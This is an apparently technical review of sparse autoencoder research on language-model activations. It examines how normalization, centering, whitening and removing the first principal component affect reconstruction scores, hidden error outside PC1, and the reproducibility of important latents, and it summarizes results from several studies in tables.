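Rebuilding the activation therefore requires storing two numbers per token, r and a, besides the active latents. LayerNorm without its learned weights differs mainly in giving each vector a length of √n. A variant based on the root mean square skips the subtraction and requires storing only the norm. With any of these methods, the average norm equals the root-mean-square norm, so extreme tokens can't make the two conventions differ.

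Unlike a dataset-wide constant, r can't be folded into the weights, because it differs from token to token. Write x′ for the activation after subtracting the coordinate mean. Multiplying the TopK encoder's output by r gives

rf = TopK(W(x′ − rb))

On the original scale, the SAE thus subtracts a bias that grows with the token's norm. A fixed bias can't reproduce this, so anyone who uses the SAE must also apply the normalization.

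The latents also lose information about absolute size. If a feature contributes a vector of length 3 to each of two token activations with norms of 10 and 30, its normalized contributions have lengths of 0.3 and 0.1. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 would keep the first and remove the second. This may be acceptable for studying the input to the next block, since that block normalizes it too. But the norm still affects the model, because it determines how much a later update of a given length changes the direction of the residual stream.

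Normalization also changes the training loss. The squared error on the original scale is r² times the squared error on the normalized scale, so training on u gives equal weight to equal relative errors. An error of 1% on a token with norm 10,000 has length 100, as long as an entire ordinary activation. The normalized loss barely penalizes such an error, even though it could obscure everything in the token's activation except the massive values.

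### How 99.96% explained can hide 33% unexplained

Because FVU weights directions by their variance, a dominant PC1 can hide errors everywhere else. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU outside PC1

Delisle and Tan call the last quantity content FVU. In their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, w is 99.888%, so everything outside PC1 has a weight of 0.112%. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly but leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total FVU is therefore about 0.00112 × 0.33 = 0.00037, so the SAEs explain about 99.96% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and learned nothing else would still explain 99.89%.

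When the error along PC1 is negligible, content FVU is 1/(1 − w) times total FVU. That factor is about 890 for these Qwen SAEs. The gap is smaller in other models, though often still large:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
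| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs look about 180 times better than those for Gemma-2-9B. Outside PC1, they are the worst in the table.

Most of the hidden error is on ordinary tokens. In Qwen, the average squared error outside PC1 is 18 times as large on the 1.9% of tokens with large norms as on ordinary tokens, but the large-norm tokens account for only about a quarter of the total. In GPT-2, large-norm tokens have less error outside PC1 than ordinary ones.

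Extreme tokens can also use up latents that would otherwise describe the text. On large-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more). Ordinary tokens had one to three such latents in GPT-2 and Pythia, but 27 in Qwen.

### Reconstruction after normalization or filtering

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on four models, using three random seeds per method. They always centered the activations. The "unit norm" method then divides each activation by its length, while "coordinate norm" also subtracts the mean of its coordinates, as in OpenAI's recipe. Norm filtering drops training activations whose centered norm is more than 10 times the median.

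They undid the preprocessing before measuring the error, so the scores below are on the original scale. The table gives content FVU on all tokens, followed by the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. They didn't report unit-norm results for Qwen or Gemma.

| Model | Standard | Unit norm | Coordinate norm | Norm-filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137; 4.11 | 0.138; 4.13 | 0.138; 4.13 | 76.9; 5.32 |
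| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221; 3.20 | 0.222; 3.19 | 0.222; 3.20 | 1.85; 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323; 2.50 | – | 0.474; 2.66 | 253; 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198; 3.04 | – | 0.195; 3.04 | 24.3; 3.77 |

Per-token normalization made little difference on three of the models and clearly worsened results on Qwen. Scoring on the original scale favors standard training, which minimizes error on that scale. Normalized training gives extreme tokens much less weight. But language-model loss on Qwen was also higher with normalization, which suggests that the extra error worsens the model's predictions.

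The filtered SAEs do very badly here because the test includes the tokens they never saw in training. On tokens below the cutoff, the comparison is much closer:

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, norm-filtered training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.195 |

Filtering slightly improves reconstruction on ordinary tokens in three models but makes it 23% worse in Qwen. One possible cause is a shared offset, which would arise if the mean used for centering still included the extreme tokens.

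The scores are consistent with this explanation. Dividing total FVU by content FVU on the ordinary tokens implies that about 95% of those tokens' squared distance from the mean lies along PC1 in Qwen, compared with 12% to 44% in the other models. Recomputing the mean after filtering would be a simple test of the explanation.

Delisle and Tan don't report separate scores for per-token normalization on ordinary tokens, so these results don't settle whether it helps on those tokens. The comparison also uses TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity coefficient λ, so it can't show the benefit of keeping extreme tokens from distorting λ.

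### FVU in released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also measured total and content FVU for published SAEs. They left out start, end and padding tokens for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, and measured OpenAI's SAEs on normalized activations. The table gives examples from each suite.

| SAE | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 9, L0 of 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, L0 of 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
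| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, L0 of 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, L0 of 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, layer 8, L0 of 32 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18, k = 50, all tokens | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, same SAE, extreme tokens filtered out | 0.329 | 0.337 |

For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs, content FVU is typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU, but there are exceptions. Of the two Gemma 2 9B SAEs, which have the same number of latents, the one at layer 21 has a lower total FVU but is worse outside PC1.

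The median ratio for Gemma Scope 2 is 2.1, which means the first principal component holds about half the variance even without special tokens. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio is 1.03 on normalized activations but 10.9 on the original scale, so whether an evaluation detects the problem can depend on the scale it uses.

Including extreme tokens improves the total FVU of the Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 18, although its error outside PC1 is very large. At layer 7, including them raises the total FVU from 0.24 to 1.02, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Scoring these SAEs fairly therefore requires a filter similar to the one used in training.

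Passage length can change the score too. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU rose from 0.024 on 128-token passages to 0.119 on 2,049-token ones, even though the SAE got no worse at reconstructing the text (content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178). The total rose because longer passages contain a smaller share of first tokens. PC1's share of the variance therefore fell from 88% to 33%, and the rest of the variance counted for more in the total score.

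## What centering, rescaling and whitening change in the learned features

Rescaling the activations doesn't change which dictionary is best, as long as the sparsity coefficient λ is adjusted to match. If SAEs trained on differently scaled copies of the same dataset learn different features, the cause is either the optimizer or a setting, such as λ, that wasn't adjusted for the scale.

In principle, centering should barely change the learned features, because free biases can absorb any constant offset, but it does make a difference during training. Without centering, some latents reconstruct the mean until the decoder bias has learned it. These latents fire on almost every token, and their directions reflect the mean more than anything in the text.

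Whitening goes further by giving each principal component its own scale, which can change which dictionary is best.

### Known directions and protein concepts

Synthetic data allow the most direct test of feature quality because the researchers know the true directions. In synthetic data with γ = 40, Simon and colleagues matched each true direction to the most similar decoder direction and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. The average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without it. In the same 50-dimensional space, 100 random directions would score about 0.35, so if the SAE had the study's default size of 100 latents, it learned almost nothing about the true features without centering.

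The researchers then tested a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, where γ is about 8. They measured how well each latent predicted each of 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of a latent's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

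| Latents | Concepts captured without centering | Concepts captured with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centering the activations added 39 concepts for the smallest dictionary, while quadrupling its size without centering added only 12. The 187 concepts tested are a favorable selection from a list of 833, since all of them had shown at least a moderate match in earlier work on a related model. This selection affects the totals more than the comparison between centering and enlarging the dictionary.

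Much of the gain from centering may come from having more live latents. In a separate ESM3 run without centering, only about 1,400 of 8,192 latents were alive. If a similar share died in the concept test, the large uncentered dictionary had fewer live latents than the small centered one.

Monosemanticity scores measure how similar a latent's top-activating inputs are to one another, using embeddings from a separate model. For ESM3, centering raised the number of latents scoring above zero from about 1,500 to about 5,000 and doubled the number scoring above 0.5. For the vision model DINOv3, almost no latents had meaningful scores until the researchers centered the data.

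Simon and colleagues conclude that the surviving latents are more monosemantic, but the ESM3 figures don't show this for the typical latent. Centering increased the total number of coherent latents, but the number scoring above 0.5 only doubled while the number with any positive score more than tripled, so a smaller fraction of the latents with positive scores passed 0.5.

Fewer dead latents don't guarantee better features. Normalizing each ESM3 activation with LayerNorm reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than one trained on the original data. LayerNorm also worsened the recovery of true directions in the synthetic data. Because LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, these results don't show the effect of multiplying a whole dataset by one constant.

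All these gains come from settings with large offsets, and none of the feature tests used a model trained on text. Centering made little difference to dead latents on GPT-2 and Pythia, so it probably wouldn't greatly improve the features learned from those models, but the study didn't measure that.

### Important latents that don't recur

Delisle and Tan centered the activations before training all their SAEs, so their results show how much the learned features still vary after centering. They trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training batches. A latent counts as recurring if another run contains a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's own is at least 0.7.

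They also ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much the language model's loss rose when they set a latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less often than randomly chosen ones. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models. In all five models, PC1 accounts for more than 90% of the variance. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1's share is 70% to 78%, around 90% of the top 50 recurred. PC1's share also varies between layers of the same model. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it is only 11%, and 96% of the top 50 recurred.

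### How several latents share PC1

Centering moves the mean of the data to zero but doesn't change the spread along the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct the variation along that component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point mostly in other directions.

Suppose a token's centered activation is 100 units long and lies exactly along PC1. One latent in that direction could reconstruct it with an activation of 100. Two latents could also reconstruct it if they were tilted 80 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides. Each would need an activation of about 288, which contributes 50 units along PC1 and 284 units perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel, leaving 100 units along PC1.

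A TopK SAE with k = 64 can use either solution, and its loss doesn't depend on how large the activations are. The sideways direction is also arbitrary, so two training runs may tilt their latents in completely different directions. Their latents then won't match, even though both SAEs reconstruct PC1 equally well.

The same geometry explains why these latents look so important. Setting one of the two to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncanceled and puts the reconstruction off by 288 units, while setting both to zero causes an error of only 100. The importance score for a single latent therefore largely measures the error from breaking the cancellation.

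Delisle and Tan found this pattern in the trained dictionaries. They measured each latent's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.03 when they are 80 degrees apart. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate, but those with intermediate alignment, which the paper calls tiles, almost never recurred. Each model had only 38 to 106 tiles, or about 1% of its working latents, but in GPT-2 they filled most of the top 50. A few dictionaries also had a latent that pointed closely along PC1, and those latents recurred in every run.

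As a further check, the researchers removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that was orthogonal to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, this caused about 98% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

The result depends partly on how one measures importance. GPT-2's massive activations occur at the first token. Excluding that position from the ranking, without changing the SAEs, raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 5.5% to 70%. Another version of the test replaces a latent's activation with another of its nonzero values instead of zero. By that measure, 83% of GPT-2's top latents recurred, compared with 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's.

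### Removing PC1 before training

Since PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition, Delisle and Tan tried keeping it away from the SAE. Write m for the mean activation and v for a unit vector along PC1. They subtract m and the component along v from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and then add both back:

x̂ = m + b + Df + (v·(x − m))v

The last term takes the PC1 component directly from the input, so it is always exact. It costs one extra number per token.

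A milder alternative is to leave the SAE unchanged and exclude latents from the importance ranking if their alignment is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the working latents. The table gives the percentage of latents that recurred in another run.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed before training | Top 50, aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
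| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The last two columns are close, so the original dictionaries already contained reproducible latents that the ranking had missed. Removing PC1 also didn't make the dictionaries as a whole much more reproducible, except in Qwen, where the overall rate rose from 47.8% to 61.4%. In GPT-2 the rate fell slightly, to 44.3%, and across the models it stayed between 44% and 68%.

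The first principal component seems to be a special case. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, removing it raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 49 more components left the share between 74% and 90%.

Removing PC1 improved reconstruction of the rest of the activations. With the same number of active latents, content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Part of this improvement comes from the extra PC1 coefficient. With one fewer active latent to compensate for it, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement, and the three other models tested kept 68% to 80%. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.065, compared with 0.115 without PC1 removal.

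The evidence on interpretability is mixed. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each top-ranked latent, and a second model used the description to predict which passages would activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. With Qwen writing the descriptions, removing PC1 raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.73 on Pythia-1.4B but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed much less.

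Excluding aligned latents or removing PC1 also made the top 50 latents more useful for controlling Pythia-1.4B. The researchers tried to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the list. This never worked with the original top 50, but it succeeded 32% of the time after excluding aligned latents and 38% after removing PC1. On Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already reproducible, the success rate stayed at 64% to 65%.

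With the 20 most informative latents, the choice of preprocessing changed average accuracy on four text classification tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. Researchers who pick latents by what they predict are therefore unlikely to notice the problem, but those who pick them by how much damage deleting them does may end up studying latents that arose by chance from the random seed.

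An experiment by Delisle and Tan comes closer to testing the effect of scale. They trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, such as those from layers 12 and 16. Only 2% to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred, whether the two outputs had a common scale or separate ones. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93%. Scaling each dataset by its own factor can't fix the problem, because it doesn't change PC1's share of that dataset's variance.

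### Adding an L1 penalty

A penalty on the size of the activations also discourages tilted latents. In the example above, one aligned latent has an activation of 100, while the two tilted ones have activations that sum to about 576, so the L1 penalty is nearly six times as large for the tilted pair.

Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At a coefficient of 0.3, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The number of tilted latents, those with intermediate alignment, grew from 65 to about 1,300, but 72% of them now recurred across SAEs.

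Ordinary ReLU SAEs, which already have an L1 penalty, showed no sign of the problem. In all eight models, 95% to 100% of their top 50 recurred. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved more like TopK SAEs. L1 penalties have become less popular because they shrink activations, but they do have the advantage of avoiding this problem.

In another GPT-2 experiment in the same paper, a penalty coefficient of 0.3 left an average of 0.05 latents active per token, and the SAE reconstructed almost nothing outside PC1. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ. One version of the code may sum the squared error over coordinates while the other averages it, which would change the effective penalty by a factor of 768.

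With no penalty, starting one latent along PC1 also raised the share of latents that recurred from 5.5% to 68%. But reconstruction outside PC1 got about 11% worse, and the autoencoder lost roughly a quarter of its working latents.

### The whitening formula

PCA whitening extends centering and rescaling to every principal component. Let eᵢ be the unit vector along component i and vᵢ the variance along it. The whitened activation has the coordinates

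yᵢ = eᵢ·(x − m) ÷ √(vᵢ + κ)

where κ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. If κ is negligible, every coordinate of y has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Multiplying each yᵢ by √(vᵢ + κ), adding up the components and adding m recovers x.

Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one component and 1 along another. Whitening moves a token that lies 200 units along the first and 3 along the second to (2, 3), so its length now comes mostly from the second component instead of the first.

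Whitening's effect on training depends on whether the code computes the reconstruction error before or after reversing the whitening. If it compares whitened vectors, an error of 1 unit along the second component adds as much to the loss as an error of 100 units along the first, so the SAE has to reconstruct low-variance directions as accurately, relative to their size, as high-variance ones. If the code reverses the whitening first, errors keep their original weights.

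Even in the second case, whitening affects the learned features. If decoder columns have length 1 in the whitened space, latent activations are in units of standard deviations. An L1 penalty is then the same for a contribution of 100 units along the first component as for 1 unit along the second. TopK also ranks latents by these activations, so latents for low-variance directions are more likely to enter the top k than they would be without whitening.

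### Whitening on SAEBench

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) test whitening on language models. They first simulate two-dimensional data by combining two sparse sources. Without whitening, the sparsest dictionary differs from the one that best matches the true directions, but after whitening the two nearly coincide.

This is partly due to using only two features. If there are as many independent sources as dimensions, and the sources have equal variance, whitening makes their directions perpendicular and therefore much easier to find. An SAE usually looks for far more features than there are dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular.

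The main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, using three penalties for ReLU and target L0 values of 80 and 160 for TopK. They trained each configuration with and without whitening, which gave 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, using the same data in the same order for both SAEs in a pair.

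They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify text, averaged over 35 tasks. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting 20 latents stops a classifier from relying on the wrong clue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting 20 latents linked to one class harms classification of only that class. The first two rows of the table are reconstruction metrics.

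| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The gain in sparse probing is the most convincing result. It is about 5.5 percentage points for both types of SAE, and the TopK pairs have the same L0 with and without whitening.

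The other two interpretability scores improved significantly only for ReLU SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation rose 372%, but from a very low starting point, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs on both tests. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that TopK's fixed number of active latents limits what whitening can do. A simpler possible explanation is that the paired ReLU SAEs had quite different L0 values, which the paper doesn't report. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same three penalty coefficients with and without whitening, although whitening changes the units of the latent activations.

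Whitening made reconstruction worse for both types. The drops were small in absolute terms, but for TopK the shortfall in preserved loss more than tripled, from 1.0% to 3.2%. Sarawatula and Klindt attribute this to whitening giving equal importance to all directions, including some that may contain only noise. Simon and colleagues likewise cite the paper as evidence that reweighting the errors improves features. But the paper's training procedure reverses the whitening before computing the loss, so the errors keep their original weights. The features must therefore have improved through a change in the latents, such as which ones fire or how easily they learn.

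The design also can't show how much of the gain requires full whitening. Whitening includes centering and rescaling, and the paper doesn't mention either step for the comparison SAEs, whose encoder subtracts nothing from its input. A run with only centering and a single rescaling constant would separate the effect of these two steps from that of the rest of whitening.

Reducing PC1's dominance probably isn't the main explanation. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the same two models, accuracy with a single latent didn't improve, going from 55.6% to 55.5% on Pythia-160M and from 59.2% to 58.5% on Gemma-2-2B. However, they used different classification tasks and smaller dictionaries.

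### Whitening compared with removing PC1

Delisle and Tan also trained whitened TopK SAEs on four models. The table gives content FVU, followed by the language model's loss when it uses the reconstructions. Every method stores 64 coefficients per token, including the PC1 coefficient.

| Model | Standard | PC1 removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137; 4.114 | 0.134; 4.116 | 0.134; 4.136 |
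| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221; 3.196 | 0.219; 3.184 | 0.218; 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323; 2.505 | 0.202; 2.465 | 0.196; 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198; 3.042 | 0.195; 3.036 | 0.200; 3.041 |

Whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% on Qwen, about as much as removing PC1 did, but made little difference on the other three models. It also increased total FVU on every model, by 5% to 13% on those three and to 2.4 times the standard value on Qwen, because the SAEs reconstructed PC1 less accurately.

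The similar results on Qwen are partly explained by the choice of κ, which the researchers set to 0.0001 times the variance along PC1. In Qwen, all the other components together hold about 0.1% of the variance, spread over 3,583 directions, so κ is roughly 300 times as large as their average variance. Whitening therefore divides nearly all of them by the same number, √κ, and PC1 by a number 100 times as large. This mostly shrinks PC1 and leaves the rest of the data in its original proportions.

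A much smaller κ would also equalize the other directions, which could change the results considerably. The comparison also covers only reconstruction. Whitening should make tilted latents less of a problem by shrinking PC1, but Delisle and Tan don't report how many of the whitened SAEs' important latents recur across seeds.
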